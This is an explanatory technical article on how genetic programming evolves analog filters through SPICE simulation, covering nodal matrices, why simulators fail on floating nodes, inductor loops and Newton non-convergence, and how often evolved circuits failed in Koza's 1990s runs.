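# Broken and numerically fragile circuits in simulator-based circuit evolution

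## How does evolution design a circuit with a simulator?

Simulator-based circuit evolution is a family of methods for designing analog circuits, whose voltages vary smoothly instead of switching between 0 and 1. A program starts with a large population of random circuits and runs a circuit simulator on each one to predict its behaviour. It then scores each circuit on how close that behaviour comes to the designer's target, and builds the next population from the higher-scoring ones. The designer supplies the target, a list of permitted components and a lot of computing time, and nobody draws a circuit diagram.

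Designing a circuit means choosing a topology (the components and how they connect) and a sizing (each component's value in ohms, farads or henrys). Researchers have made good progress on sizing circuits whose topology a person has chosen. Finding the topology remains largely an open problem, according to *SPECS* (2026), a paper on a system that evolves both together. Evolution suits the job because it can change a topology in discrete jumps and needs only a score for each circuit.

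### A circuit as a list of lines

The simulator is nearly always some version of SPICE, a family of programs that began at Berkeley in the 1970s. SPICE takes a circuit in the form of a netlist, which is plain text with one component per line. Here is a complete small circuit:

```
V1  in   0    dc 0 ac 1
R1  in   out  1k
C1  out  0    100n
```

The first letter of each line gives the type of component: V for a voltage source, R for a resistor, C for a capacitor. The next two entries name the nodes at its ends. A node is a point where component terminals join and share one voltage, so R1 and C1 are connected if both lines contain the same node name, here `out`. Node 0 is ground, the reference from which SPICE measures every other voltage, and every netlist must include it. The last entries give the values, which are 1,000 ohms for the resistor, 100 nanofarads for the capacitor, and, for the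 source, a steady voltage of zero plus a 1-volt test signal for frequency analysis.

Changing `1k` to `2k` alters the sizing, while even a single change to a node name alters the topology and can make a useful circuit useless. As written, the three lines make a crude lowpass filter. Low-frequency signals reach `out` almost unchanged, while high-frequency signals pass to ground through the capacitor. At frequency f the output amplitude is 1/√(1 + (f/f<sub>c</sub>)²) volts, where f<sub>c</sub> = 1/(2πRC), here about 1,592 Hz.

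### What the simulator computes

SPICE can analyse the same netlist in several ways, four of which matter here. The *Ngspice User's Manual* (Vogt, Atkinson and colleagues, 2026) documents how each works in ngspice, the open-source descendant of the last Berkeley version.

The operating-point analysis finds the steady voltages and currents of a circuit in which nothing changes with time. An inductor then behaves like a plain wire and a capacitor like a gap, and ngspice treats them that way. A DC sweep repeats the calculation while stepping an input through a range of values, which gives a curve of output against input.

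An AC analysis computes a circuit's response to small sine waves at a list of frequencies. The simulator first finds the operating point, then replaces every diode and transistor with a straight-line approximation that holds near that point, and solves the resulting linear circuit at each frequency. For the three-line filter above, the results would follow the square-root formula. A transient analysis also starts from a DC solution, but it computes voltages moment by moment, for instance after a sudden step at the input.

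Both the AC and the transient analysis depend on an operating point by default, even for a filter with only capacitors and inductors, which has nothing to linearise. If the simulator cannot find steady voltages for the circuit, an AC analysis stops before calculating the response at any frequency, even if the filter might have worked well at 1,000 Hz.

### One evaluation, from program tree to netlist

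Much of this field goes back to work that the computer scientist John Koza and four co-authors published in 1997. They applied a single procedure to eight analog design problems, including filters, an amplifier and a temperature sensor, and got a satisfactory circuit on the first or second run of each. For each problem, they supplied mainly the number of inputs and outputs, the types of component available and a measure of success. The procedure is a form of genetic programming, which evolves small computer programs.

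A program is a tree of functions and a circuit is a network with loops, so the method needs a way to turn a program into a circuit. In *The Design of Analog Circuits by Means of Genetic Programming*, Koza, Bennett and colleagues borrowed the idea of growth from biology. Every circuit starts as the same embryonic circuit, which has an input source, a fixed source resistor, a fixed load resistor across which the output appears, and one or more modifiable wires between them. The program tree is a set of instructions for altering those wires. Some functions turn a wire into a component. Others change the topology, for example by putting a copy of a component in series or parallel with the original, or by adding a connection to ground.

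Their example tree has two branches, one for each of two modifiable wires. In the left branch, the function C first turns the wire into a capacitor. A small subtree of additions and subtractions produces a number that sets the capacitor's value on a logarithmic scale spanning ten orders of magnitude. SERIES then adds a new wire and a copy of the capacitor in series with the original. Three more subtrees continue the development, one for each of these three components. The right branch flips the polarity of its wire, which has no effect because a wire has no polarity, then waits a step, turns the wire into an inductor and stops.

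Once all the functions have run, the program writes the finished circuit as a netlist and passes it to SPICE. Koza's group had to modify the 217,000-line simulator considerably to run it inside their own system. They chose the analysis to suit the problem, using an AC analysis for filters. For a circuit meant to output the square root of its input, they used a DC sweep over 21 input voltages from −250 to +250 millivolts. For a robot controller with two inputs, they used a nested sweep, which stepped one input through its whole range for each value of the other.

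The last step turns the simulated voltages into a fitness, the single number that selection uses to compare circuits. In Koza's work, and in most of the work discussed below, a lower fitness is better and zero is perfect.

### The lowpass filter task

One of these problems appears throughout the literature on broken circuits. The task is to design a filter, using only inductors and capacitors, that passes frequencies below 1,000 Hz and blocks those above 2,000 Hz. The input has an amplitude of 2 volts. Because the source and load resistors are equal, half of that reaches the output when the filter blocks none of it. The target is therefore 1 volt in the passband (the frequencies to let through) and 0 volts in the stopband (the frequencies to block).

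SPICE computes the output at 101 frequencies from 1 Hz to 100,000 Hz, 20 to each factor of ten, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The ngspice tutorial *Circuit with Passive Elements, Small Signal AC* sweeps the same range with the one-line command `ac dec 10 1 100k`, which gives 51 points; writing 20 in place of 10 gives Koza's 101. The fitness is then

F = Σ W(d<sub>i</sub>) · d<sub>i</sub>

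where d<sub>i</sub> is the absolute difference between the simulated and the target voltage at frequency i, and W is a weight that depends on whether the difference is tolerable.

| Frequencies | Points | Target | Weight 1 | Weight 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1,000 Hz (passband) | 61 | 1 V | output from 0.970 to 1 V | output below 0.970 V |
| between 1,000 and 2,000 Hz ("don't care") | 5 | none | no error counted | no error counted |
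| 2,000 to 100,000 Hz (stopband) | 35 | 0 V | output up to 1 mV | output above 1 mV |

The spacing puts the first stopband point at 1,995 Hz, not exactly 2,000 Hz. The printed rule gives no weight for a passband voltage above 1 volt. In theory it doesn't need one, because a network of ideal inductors and capacitors between two equal resistors can never deliver more than half the source voltage, which is 1 volt here. A simulated output clearly above 1 volt would therefore indicate a calculation error.

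Alongside the fitness, Koza and colleagues counted "hits", the number of frequencies at which the output was acceptable or did not matter. The table below illustrates the scale with some easy cases. The first three rows are calculated from the formula, with the small resistor-capacitor circuit driven directly by its own 1-volt source. The last row is a filter that Koza's system evolved.

| Circuit | Fitness | Hits |
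|---|---|---|
| Output stuck at 0 V | 610 | 40 |
| Plain wire, 1 V at every frequency | 350 | 66 |
| The three-line resistor-capacitor filter | about 72 | 58 |
| Ladder filter from generation 32 of one run | 0.00781 | 101 |

The resistor-capacitor filter misses the stopband target at all 35 points and has fewer hits than a bare wire, but its fitness is almost five times better than the wire's because its errors shrink steadily as the frequency rises. Selection uses fitness, so it would favor the filter. The experimenter uses hits only to tell when a circuit meets the specification. A circuit with no output also gets an ordinary score, because zero output is correct across the whole stopband.

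### Generations

Once every circuit in the population has a fitness, the program picks parents, favouring those with low values. Crossover takes two parent trees and swaps a randomly chosen subtree of one for a subtree of the other. Koza's version respects the subtree's type, so arithmetic never replaces a circuit-building instruction. Mutation replaces a subtree with a randomly generated one. The offspring form the next population, which the simulator evaluates in turn, and each such round is called a generation.

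Neither operation uses any electrical knowledge. Crossover can insert half an amplifier into the middle of a filter, and matching types guarantees only that the resulting tree will run and produce some netlist. The simulation then tests whether that netlist describes a sensible circuit.

For each of their six problems, Koza's group used a population of 640,000 circuits, with 10,000 on each of 64 processors. In every generation, each processor sent some of its fitter circuits to its four neighbours. The ladder filter in the table appeared in generation 32. The random starting population counts as generation 0, so the run had gone through 33 populations by then, or about 21 million circuits.

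Later systems kept the same loop but changed what evolves. In *SpiceMixer*, Uhlich, Bonetti and colleagues (2025) dropped the program tree and applied crossover, mutation and pruning to the lines of the netlist itself, so the method can handle any component that SPICE accepts. Other groups evolve strings that a grammar decodes into netlists, or build the circuit piece by piece as a graph. In the newest variant, a language model proposes some of the netlists. Uhlich, Gençer and colleagues (2026), in *Spicing up Genetic Netlist Generation with LLMs*, show the model some of the best circuits so far and ask it for a new netlist, which then goes through SPICE and selection like any other. They write that "simulation remains the source of truth". As in systems since the 1990s, the result is therefore only as good as the simulation and the rule for scoring it.

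### Every netlist needs a number

When SPICE gives an error message, a human engineer reads it, fixes the circuit and tries again. An evolutionary run that evaluates 21 million circuits cannot stop for an engineer to fix the ones that fail. Its evaluator, the code that computes a fitness from a netlist, has to return a value for every netlist, including those the simulator cannot solve. In Koza's experiments, SPICE could not simulate a large majority of the random circuits in generation 0, and crossover and mutation produced more such circuits in later generations.

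Bad circuits come in three kinds, and much of the confusion about them comes from lumping the kinds together.

An unsimulatable circuit is one for which the simulator returns no usable result. For example, if a second capacitor replaces the resistor in the three-line netlist, node `out` sits between two capacitors and has no path for steady current to ground. This breaks one of the rules that Vogt and colleagues list for a valid ngspice circuit. There is then no voltage to compare with the target, so the experimenter has to choose what fitness to assign. Koza's group used a very large fixed penalty. Whether a circuit is unsimulatable depends on the simulator as well as the circuit. Two capacitors in series can be built on a bench, and another program, or the same one with other settings, may well accept the netlist.

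A degenerate circuit simulates without errors but is trivial or faulty, like the circuit stuck at 0 volts and the bare wire. Their scores of 610 and 350 are correct, in that the simulated voltages are what the real circuits would produce. The harm such circuits do, if any, depends on the fitness measure and the rest of the population. A bare wire is a very poor filter, but it is among the better parents available in a population where most circuits have failed to simulate.

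A numerically fragile circuit can be simulated and may score very well, but its simulated behaviour changes materially with different solver settings or on a different simulator. SPICE solves circuits with diodes and transistors by repeated approximation and stops when successive answers agree closely enough. By default, ngspice requires node voltages to settle to within 0.1 per cent or one microvolt, whichever is larger. This is accurate enough for nearly all circuits that an engineer would draw. Evolved circuits may not resemble those, and a search that tries millions of them will favour any whose simulation error improves their score.

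The evaluator can detect the first two kinds from a single run. An unsimulatable circuit produces no result, and a simple check of the output voltages will catch most degenerate circuits. A fragile circuit produces a full set of plausible voltages and a good fitness, so the evaluator needs a second simulation under different conditions to distinguish it from a sound design.

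## Why does a simulator fail on some circuits?

SPICE turns a netlist into simultaneous equations and solves them for the circuit's voltages and currents. It can fail because the equations have no unique solution, or because they have a valid solution that its search doesn't find. The evaluator gets an error message in both cases, but the two failures affect different circuits.

### From a netlist to a matrix

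A simulator starts from Kirchhoff's current law, under which the currents leaving a node add up to zero. Writing this equation for every node except ground gives as many equations as unknown voltages. This works as long as each component's current can be calculated from the voltages at its ends. A resistor's current is G(v<sub>1</sub> − v<sub>2</sub>), where G is its conductance, 1/R, in siemens. An ideal voltage source's current can't be calculated this way, because a 5-volt source holds 5 volts whatever current the rest of the circuit draws. An inductor at direct current has the same problem, since it acts as a wire with 0 volts across it and any current through it.

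*The Modified Nodal Approach to Network Analysis* (Ho, Ruehli and Brennan, 1975) treats the current through each voltage source and inductor as an extra unknown and adds the component's own law as an extra equation. The matrix then has one row for every node except ground, plus one for every voltage source and inductor. A program builds it by going through the netlist line by line and adding a small fixed pattern of entries for each component. This procedure doesn't check whether the circuit makes sense.

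For the three-line filter in the previous section, with E standing for the steady voltage of the source, the equations at direct current are:

```
             v_in   v_out   i_V1       right side
node in    [  G      -G      1  ]          0
node out   [ -G       G      0  ]          0
source V1  [  1       0      0  ]          E
```

The capacitor contributes nothing because it is an open circuit at direct current. The bottom row gives v_in = E, the middle row then gives v_out = E, and the top row gives a source current of zero. The equations have exactly one solution, so the operating point exists and the AC analysis can go ahead.

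### Circuits with no unique solution

With a second capacitor in place of the resistor, the unsimulatable example from the previous section, every G disappears:

```
             v_in   v_out   i_V1       right side
node in    [  0       0      1  ]          0
node out   [  0       0      0  ]          0
source V1  [  1       0      0  ]          E
```

The row for `out` contains only zeros, so its equation is 0 = 0, which is true for any voltage at `out`. The equations therefore have infinitely many solutions, and the matrix is singular. A node like `out` is called a floating node. At any frequency above zero, the two capacitors form a voltage divider with an output of C<sub>1</sub>/(C<sub>1</sub> + C<sub>2</sub>) times the input, but the simulator fails at the DC operating point, before it starts the AC analysis.

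A floating part of a circuit can contain more than one node, and then it produces no row of zeros. If two nodes share a resistor and only capacitors link them to everything else, their rows are (G, −G) and (−G, G). Each row is the negative of the other, so one of them is redundant. Kundert and Clifford describe the general case in *Achieving Accurate Results with a Circuit Simulator*. The voltages within a floating part are well defined relative to one another, but they can all rise or fall together without violating Kirchhoff's law. Rounding can leave a value of perhaps 10<sup>−19</sup> where exact arithmetic gives zero, and dividing by it would produce a voltage made of rounding error. To prevent this, SPICE has a setting called PIVTOL, the smallest entry that the solver should use as a divisor, which defaults to 10<sup>−13</sup>.

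Voltage sources fail in a different way. Suppose a 5-volt source and a 3-volt source both connect node `a` to ground, alongside a resistor of conductance G:

```
             v_a    i_1     i_2        right side
node a     [  G      1       1  ]          0
source 1   [  1      0       0  ]          5
source 2   [  1      0       0  ]          3
```

The last two rows require v_a to be both 5 and 3, so there is no solution. Changing the 3 to a 5 removes the contradiction and sets the voltage to 5 volts, but the equations still fix only the sum of the two source currents, not each current. SPICE fails on two equal sources as well, because the change affects only the right-hand side and the matrix is still singular. The equations for two real batteries in parallel would have a unique solution, because each battery has some internal resistance.

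Two inductors in parallel produce the very same matrix. Let them both run from node `a` to ground, and let an input voltage E feed the node through the resistor:

```
               v_a    i_1     i_2        right side
node a       [  G      1       1  ]         G·E
inductor 1   [  1      0       0  ]          0
inductor 2   [  1      0       0  ]          0
```

Each inductor is a 0-volt branch at direct current, so both inductors give the same equation, v_a = 0. The total current is G·E, but any split between the inductors satisfies the equations. According to Kundert and Clifford, an arbitrary current can circulate forever around a loop of ideal inductors. An engineer would accept the circuit, since two coils in parallel act as one coil with lower inductance and the resistance of real wire determines how the current divides.

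Whether a supply shorted to ground makes the simulation fail depends on how the netlist makes the short. If a wire merges the supply node with ground, both ends of a 5-volt source are node 0, and the source's row in the matrix equation becomes 0 = 5. If an inductor makes the short, the DC matrix is again the one for two parallel voltage sources, with 5 and 0 on the right-hand side, so the equations contradict each other. A short through a 1-milliohm resistor is degenerate but solvable, and SPICE reports a current of 5,000 amperes without an error.

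The rules in the manuals cover all these cases. *SPICE Version 2G6 User's Guide*, released in 1983 by Vladimirescu, Zhang and colleagues, prohibits loops of voltage sources and inductors. It also prohibits cut-sets of current sources and capacitors, meaning sets of such components whose removal would split the circuit in two. Every node must have a direct-current path to ground and at least two connections. Vogt and colleagues repeat these rules for ngspice in 2026. The two-connection rule is stricter than the mathematics requires. A resistor with one loose end gives that end the row G(v<sub>end</sub> − v<sub>a</sub>) = 0, which has a unique solution, the voltage at the other end. A capacitor with a loose end, however, leaves a row of zeros.

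For circuits made of positive resistors, inductors, capacitors and independent sources, the prohibited loops and cut-sets are the only causes of a singular matrix at direct current. The matrices above do not contain inductances or capacitances. So in the lowpass filter task, only a change of topology can make a circuit impossible to simulate at its operating point, and changing component values cannot fix it.

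### Newton iteration on one diode

Diodes and transistors bring in equations that no single matrix can represent. Take a 5-volt supply, a 1,000-ohm resistor and a diode to ground. A diode's current is I<sub>S</sub>(e<sup>v/V<sub>T</sub></sup> − 1), where V<sub>T</sub> is about 25.9 millivolts at 27 °C and I<sub>S</sub> is typically around 10<sup>−14</sup> amperes. The current balance at the diode is

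f(v) = (v − 5)/1000 + 10<sup>−14</sup>(e<sup>v/0.0259</sup> − 1) = 0

and ordinary algebra will not isolate v. SPICE uses Newton iteration instead. It guesses a voltage, replaces the diode's curve with its tangent at that voltage, and solves the resulting linear circuit by the matrix method above. The solution becomes the next guess. For a single unknown, each step is v<sub>new</sub> = v − f(v)/f′(v), where f′ is the slope.

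Once the guess is close, this is extremely fast. Kundert, in *DC Analysis*, a chapter of his book on SPICE and the simulator Spectre, notes that each iteration then roughly squares the error. Far from the solution it can behave very badly. Starting from 0 volts, the diode circuit goes like this:

| Iteration | Diode voltage | Diode current at that voltage |
|---|---|---|
| start | 0 V | 0 |
| 1 | 5.000 V | about 10<sup>70</sup> A |
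| 2 | 4.974 V | about 3 × 10<sup>69</sup> A |
| 3 | 4.948 V | about 10<sup>69</sup> A |
| about 170 | 0.693 V | 4.3 mA |

At 0 volts the diode hardly conducts, so its tangent is almost flat and the first step overshoots to the full supply voltage. There the exponential is so steep that each iteration lowers the estimate by only V<sub>T</sub>. By default, ngspice stops after 100 iterations, before it reaches the answer of 0.693 volts. A 20-volt supply would be worse because e<sup>20/0.0259</sup> is too large for the computer's standard number format.

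SPICE avoids this problem by limiting the steps. When an iteration proposes a big jump in a diode's voltage, a limiting function substitutes a much smaller one. *Well-Posed Models of Memristive Devices* (2016) gives the example of a device with a steep exponential-type curve in series with a 1-ohm resistor and a 1,000-volt source. Newton's method converged in 4 iterations with a suitable limiting function, but had not converged after 100 without one. According to the same paper, the only limiting functions available 40 years after SPICE appeared were the original three, one for junctions and two for field-effect transistors. A device with another kind of curve has no limiting function unless the author of its model writes one.

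### When does the iteration stop?

The previous section gave the stopping rule for voltages in rough form. In full, ngspice requires for each node n

|v<sub>n</sub><sup>(k+1)</sup> − v<sub>n</sub><sup>(k)</sup>| ≤ RELTOL · v<sub>max</sub> + VNTOL

where k counts the iterations and v<sub>max</sub> is the larger of the two voltages in absolute value. The currents through diodes and transistors must pass a similar test with ABSTOL in place of VNTOL. For currents, the simulator compares the device's value from the last iteration with the tangent's prediction. These are the main settings, with the ngspice defaults:

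| Setting | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| RELTOL | allowed change, as a fraction of the value | 0.001 |
| VNTOL | allowed change in a voltage near zero | 1 microvolt |
| ABSTOL | allowed change in a current near zero | 1 picoampere |
| GMIN | conductance added across semiconductor junctions | 10<sup>−12</sup> siemens |
| ITL1 | iterations allowed for an operating point | 100 |
| ITL2 | iterations allowed per point of a DC sweep | 50 |
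| ITL4 | iterations allowed per moment of a transient analysis | 10 |

Vladimirescu and colleagues gave the same voltage and current tolerances in 1983, so most published work on evolved circuits probably used them unless the experimenters changed them. For the diode at 0.693 volts, the allowed change is about 0.7 millivolts. VNTOL and ABSTOL matter only for tiny signals, which *Accuracy and Integration Methods*, a help page for the commercial simulator SIMetrix, puts at below 1 millivolt for voltages and 1 nanoampere for currents. Without them, a node at exactly 0 volts might have to settle more precisely than the computer's rounding allows, and the iteration would never stop.

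The convergence test compares each answer only with the previous one. If the iteration is moving slowly, two successive answers can agree closely while both are wrong, which Kundert calls false convergence. According to Kundert, most descendants of SPICE use indirect tests, which occasionally fail, instead of checking directly that the currents at each node add up to zero. Kundert and Clifford also warn that a RELTOL of 0.001 does not mean that the answer is accurate to 0.1 per cent.

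GMIN in the table is a tiny conductance, equivalent to a resistor of a million megohms, that SPICE adds in parallel with every semiconductor junction. It gives direct current a path at nodes that would otherwise float when a transistor switches off completely, but it slightly alters the circuit. Kundert warns in *Simulator Options* that a GMIN large enough to help convergence is also large enough to harm accuracy. GMIN does not help floating nodes in a filter made only of inductors and capacitors, because the filter contains no junctions.

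### Cycling, diverging and stuck

Kundert lists three conditions that together guarantee that Newton iteration will converge. The component curves must be smooth, the solution must be isolated (no other solutions right next to it), and the first guess must be close enough to the solution. None of these is certain in circuit simulation. He adds that "there is no practical algorithm that always works".

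A poor first guess can send the iteration into an endless cycle. *Nano-Sim* (2007), a paper on simulating nanoscale devices, describes iterations that oscillate between two points although the circuit itself does not oscillate. The same thing can happen when a source draws 2 milliamperes out of a node and the only other component there carries v³ − 2v milliamperes to ground at a voltage of v volts. Between about −0.8 and +0.8 volts, this component has negative resistance, meaning that its current falls as the voltage rises. The currents balance when v³ − 2v + 2 = 0. Newton iteration from 0 volts gives 1 volt, then 0, then 1, and so on until the iteration limit. However, the circuit has exactly one operating point, at −1.77 volts, and a physical version with a little capacitance at the node would settle there.

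Transistor circuits can also produce singular matrices partway through an iteration. Kundert and Clifford give the example of a CMOS inverter, a pair of transistors that turns a high input into a low output and vice versa. If the transistor model is oversimplified, then at some input both transistors pass a current that does not depend on the output voltage. A range of output voltages then satisfies the equations, and the tangent circuit has no unique solution. They also mention long chains of amplifiers, whose combined gain can cause an overflow in the matrix calculation.

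Feedback can also make a simulator fail. Kundert gives the example of a latch, a two-state memory circuit with three operating points: output high, output low and an unstable one halfway between. A simulator is as likely to find the unstable point as either of the others, if it finds any. Vogt and colleagues and Vladimirescu and colleagues both expect direct-current analysis to fail on circuits with positive feedback unless the user helps, for instance by suggesting starting voltages. A designer who draws a latch knows roughly what voltages to expect, but an evolutionary program that has wired an output back to an input at random has no such estimate. The manuals also advise checking for mistakes in the connections, but the program has no intended circuit to compare them with.

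A simulator may also output numbers when its iteration fails to converge. The 1983 version of SPICE printed the last iteration's node voltages before stopping, but according to its guide, these need not be close to the solution. An evaluator that reads voltages from the output file without checking for the error message could score them as valid results.

### Second attempts: GMIN stepping and source stepping

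When plain Newton iteration fails, a modern simulator changes the circuit into an easier one, solves that, and works back to the original in small steps. It uses each solution as the first guess for the next step. Ngspice tries GMIN stepping first, then source stepping, then an optional transient run.

GMIN stepping adds conductances that swamp the awkward devices. In one common version, as *Robust and Efficient Power Flow Convergence with G-min Stepping Homotopy Method* (2019) explains, a large conductance connects every node to ground, so the solution is practically zero everywhere. The simulator then reduces the conductances step by step. On the cubic component above, this works well:

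| Added conductance | Operating point |
|---|---|
| 10 millisiemens | −0.25 V |
| 3 millisiemens | −1.00 V |
| 1 millisiemens | −1.52 V |
| none | −1.77 V |

Newton iteration easily gets from each voltage to the next. But if a filter has a floating node, the added conductance makes its matrix solvable only temporarily, because the row of zeros returns once all of that conductance is removed.

Source stepping sets all supplies to zero, where the solution is usually trivial, and ramps them up to full strength. It fails on the same cubic circuit. As the source increases from zero, the voltage rises gradually from 0 to about +0.8 volts. At 54 per cent of full strength that solution disappears and the only one left is at −1.6 volts, so the previous solution is a poor guess for the next step. Kundert and Clifford point out that stepping methods rely on the solution changing continuously, which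 it does not do here.

One remedy is pseudo-transient analysis, in which the simulator adds capacitors that turn abrupt jumps into gradual changes, then simulates the circuit over time until the voltages stop changing. According to SIMetrix's *DC Operating Point Algorithms*, this nearly always succeeds but is generally the slowest strategy, so SIMetrix tries it last. It can still fail if the added capacitors make the circuit oscillate. Its speed depends heavily on the values of the added components, which *BoA-PTA, A Bayesian Optimization Accelerated Error-Free SPICE Solver* (2021) attempts to choose automatically. By default, the ngspice version simulates 10 microseconds and takes the final voltages as the operating point, even if a slow circuit has not settled by then. A node charging from zero with a time constant of 100 microseconds would be only about a tenth of the way to its final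 voltage.

Mathematicians have proved that some of these stepping methods always reach a solution in theory, but Roychowdhury and Melville (2006) found that existing ones often failed on large circuits of MOS transistors, the type used in most chips. Some did worse than plain Newton iteration.

### "Timestep too small"

A transient analysis solves the circuit equations again at each time point. In Ho, Ruehli and Brennan's method, a capacitor C is replaced over a time step h by a conductance C/h in parallel with a current source that carries over its charge from the previous step. The simulator then runs Newton iteration, starting from the previous voltages. If the iteration fails, SPICE retries with a shorter step, and if the step becomes too small, it stops with the message "Timestep too small", as Altium's *Simulation Troubleshooting* describes.

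Shorter steps normally help because the previous voltages become a better guess. Kundert and Clifford identify two exceptions. The first is a device model with a capacitance that jumps in value. Since C/h grows as the step h shrinks, a shorter step makes the faulty capacitance dominate the equations. The second is a latch or similar circuit with no capacitance at a crucial node. The voltage there switches in zero time, so no step is short enough. Physical circuits always have some capacitance, so such a netlist is incomplete. Evolved netlists will often be incomplete in this way unless the transistor models include capacitance.

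The message means different things in different programs. According to Cadence's *PSpice User Guide*, either the iteration failed even at the smallest step or a signal changed too fast for that step. In SIMetrix, it means only that the circuit needed a step shorter than the minimum to keep the error within bounds. If an evaluator logs only the message, the log doesn't show whether the solver failed to converge or the circuit was very fast.

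### Filters and amplifiers fail differently

A circuit of resistors, inductors and capacitors is linear, so a simulator can solve its equations without iterating from a guess. It solves one matrix equation for the operating point and one more for each frequency. Apart from errors in the netlist's text, such a circuit therefore fails only when a matrix is singular. This nearly always happens at the operating point, with the rare exception of a loss-free resonance exactly at a simulated frequency. A program can find all the operating-point failures beforehand by inspecting the connections, and Kundert and Clifford note that simulators include a topology checker for this purpose.

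Circuits with transistors can have all the same faults and can also fail to converge. Inspecting the connections can't reliably predict convergence failures, because convergence depends on component values, the first guess and the solver's settings. Raising the iteration limit, ITL1, sometimes makes a failed simulation succeed, though Kundert sees no further gain beyond 1,000 iterations. In a filter run, a penalty for failed simulations therefore falls on circuits with identifiable flaws in their netlists, but in an amplifier run it also falls on some circuits that the simulator would have solved from a different first guess.

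Even when the circuit is a filter, the failure may come from the simulator's procedure. Analog Devices' *SPICE Differentiation* says that any physical circuit meets the conditions for reliable Newton iteration, but that Berkeley SPICE's device models often violate them. The two-capacitor divider is a linear example. With the option NOOPAC, which skips the operating point for purely linear circuits, ngspice can go straight to the AC analysis and find the divider's flat response. According to GNU's *OPTIONS command*, Gnucap, the GNU project's simulator, prints an "open circuit" error and then adds a conductance of GMIN from the node between the capacitors to ground, which makes the same netlist solvable.

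## How do evolving populations produce circuits that cannot be simulated?

Selection removes most of the unsimulatable circuits in a random population within a few generations. The most detailed figures come from John Koza's group, which recorded the share of circuits that SPICE could not simulate in three mid-1990s runs that evolved filters.

### How many circuits fail

Koza, Bennett and Andre (1999) report two of these runs in *Method and apparatus for automated design of complex structures using genetic programming*, a patent they filed in 1996. Both runs evolved a lowpass filter with 320,000 circuits per generation. One used a basic set of circuit-building functions. The other, called the CUT run below, added reusable subroutines and a function, CUT, that removes a component. The third run, which Koza's group published in 1996, evolved an asymmetric bandpass filter with 640,000 circuits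 per generation. Such a filter lets through one band of frequencies, with different requirements on either side of it.

| Generation | Lowpass, basic functions | Lowpass, CUT run | Asymmetric bandpass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72% | 98% | 78% |
| 1 | 31% | 84% | 37% |
| 2 | 16% | 77% | average of 13.7% from generation 2 to 202 |
| 3 | 15% | 41% | |
| 4 | not given | 15% | |
| later | 7% by generation 10 | 6% to 12% | |

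Only about 6,400 circuits in the CUT run's first population could be simulated, but four generations later the run had caught up with the basic run. None of the three runs eliminated failures. In the bandpass run, a failure rate of 13.7 per cent in a population of 640,000 meant about 88,000 failed circuits per generation, or nearly 18 million over those 201 generations.

The patent also gives the average fitness of the basic run's population, which allows a rough check on the percentages because the huge penalty for failed circuits makes up nearly all of the average. The patent puts the penalty at 10<sup>8</sup>, but the generation 0 average of 7,232,192 would then mean that only 7 per cent of circuits failed. A penalty of 10<sup>7</sup> gives 72 per cent, which matches the reported share, and 32 per cent in generation 1, where the patent reports 31. If the penalty in that run was really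 10<sup>7</sup>, the averages for generations 5 and 13 imply failure shares of about 13 and 9 per cent, so the share stopped falling at somewhat under a tenth.

The patent does not break these percentages down by cause. The program gave the same penalty to netlists that it rejected before SPICE started, circuits that caused arithmetic errors during simulation, and circuits that used more than 300 kilobytes of memory. Koza and colleagues describe the memory limit as an indirect limit on simulation time. A large circuit could therefore count as unsimulatable even if nothing was electrically wrong with it. Each column of the table also comes from a single run.

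### Why the share falls so quickly

Before these experiments, Koza's group worried that hardly any random circuits could be simulated and that crossover would rarely produce a working circuit even from working parents, but neither problem occurred. They suggest that selection quickly moves the population into a region of the search space where simulatable parents tend to have simulatable offspring. The surviving program trees contain fragments that fit together, so a fragment from one survivor is much more likely to work in another than a random subtree is.

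The figures support part of this. In the basic run, crossover produced 89 per cent of each new generation, copying 10 per cent and mutation 1 per cent. Copies of simulatable circuits are simulatable, so most of the 31 per cent of circuits that failed in generation 1 must have come from crossover. This means that about a third of crossovers failed in that generation, compared with 72 per cent of random trees. By generation 10, fewer than a tenth of crossovers failed.

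But some offspring are safe simply because the change did not affect the wiring. The best tree in generation 0 of the basic run had 30 points, 13 of which were numbers or subtractions that set component values. Swapping one of these for arithmetic from another tree changes only an inductance or capacitance, which cannot make this kind of filter unsolvable at its operating point. If the program was equally likely to choose any point for the swap, more than four in ten crossovers into that tree could not have created such a fault.

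Crossover is also harmless when it changes an unused subroutine, because the circuit stays the same. Each program in the CUT run had two main branches and four subroutines, which the main branches did not have to use. The best program of generation 35 used only one subroutine. The other three held 265 of its 358 points, so nearly three quarters of the program had no effect on the circuit. The falling failure rate therefore reflects both good fragments and changes that had no effect, and the patent's counts cannot separate the two.

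The slow start of the CUT run may have been due more to selection than to crossover. Suppose the program picks each parent as the best of seven circuits drawn at random, a common rule in genetic programming. When 72 per cent of the population has failed, about 10 per cent of draws contain only failed circuits and so produce a failed parent. When 98 per cent has failed, 87 per cent of draws do. Most parents in the CUT run's first round would then have been unsimulatable, so a failure rate of 84 per cent among their offspring would be unsurprising. Other selection rules would give different figures, but under most of them a population with 2 per cent working circuits will recover more slowly than one with 28 per cent.

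### Connected circuits with unsolvable equations

In Koza's 1997 paper, SPICE could not simulate most of the random circuits, even though the circuit-building functions always keep the circuit connected. This also happened in the basic lowpass run. Every function in that run left either two or three connections at each node, so no component could have a loose end and no part of the circuit could become disconnected, yet 72 per cent of the first population could not be simulated.

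The connection rule is weaker than it looks, because it says nothing about what kind of component makes the connection. A node between two capacitors obeys the rule and still has no path for steady current. Two of the most basic growth functions produce exactly the faults described in the previous section:

| Function | Applied to a capacitor | Applied to an inductor |
|---|---|---|
| SERIES (adds a copy in series, with a new wire between) | floating node between two capacitors | harmless, two inductors in a row |
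| PSS (adds a copy in parallel, joined by two new wires) | harmless, two capacitors side by side | loop of two inductors |

These are the results if later functions don't change the new wires. SERIES and PSS copy whichever component they are applied to, so a random tree will apply them to the wrong one about as often as to the right one.

The best of the 320,000 circuits in generation 0 of the basic run came close to this fault. Its program began like the example tree in the first section, with SERIES copying a capacitor. A later function turned part of the wire between the two capacitors into an inductor, and another replaced the second capacitor with an inductor. The result was one capacitor and two inductors in a row, which SPICE can solve. If the program had kept the second capacitor, the middle inductor would have had a capacitor on each side. Both of its ends would have floated, and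 the simulation would have failed.

Something similar happened in the best circuit of generation 35 in the CUT run. PSS copied an inductor, which would normally make a loop, but the program turned one of the two joining wires into a 0.112-nanofarad capacitor, which breaks the loop for steady current. Few people would draw the resulting triangle of two inductors and a capacitor, but it simulates without trouble.

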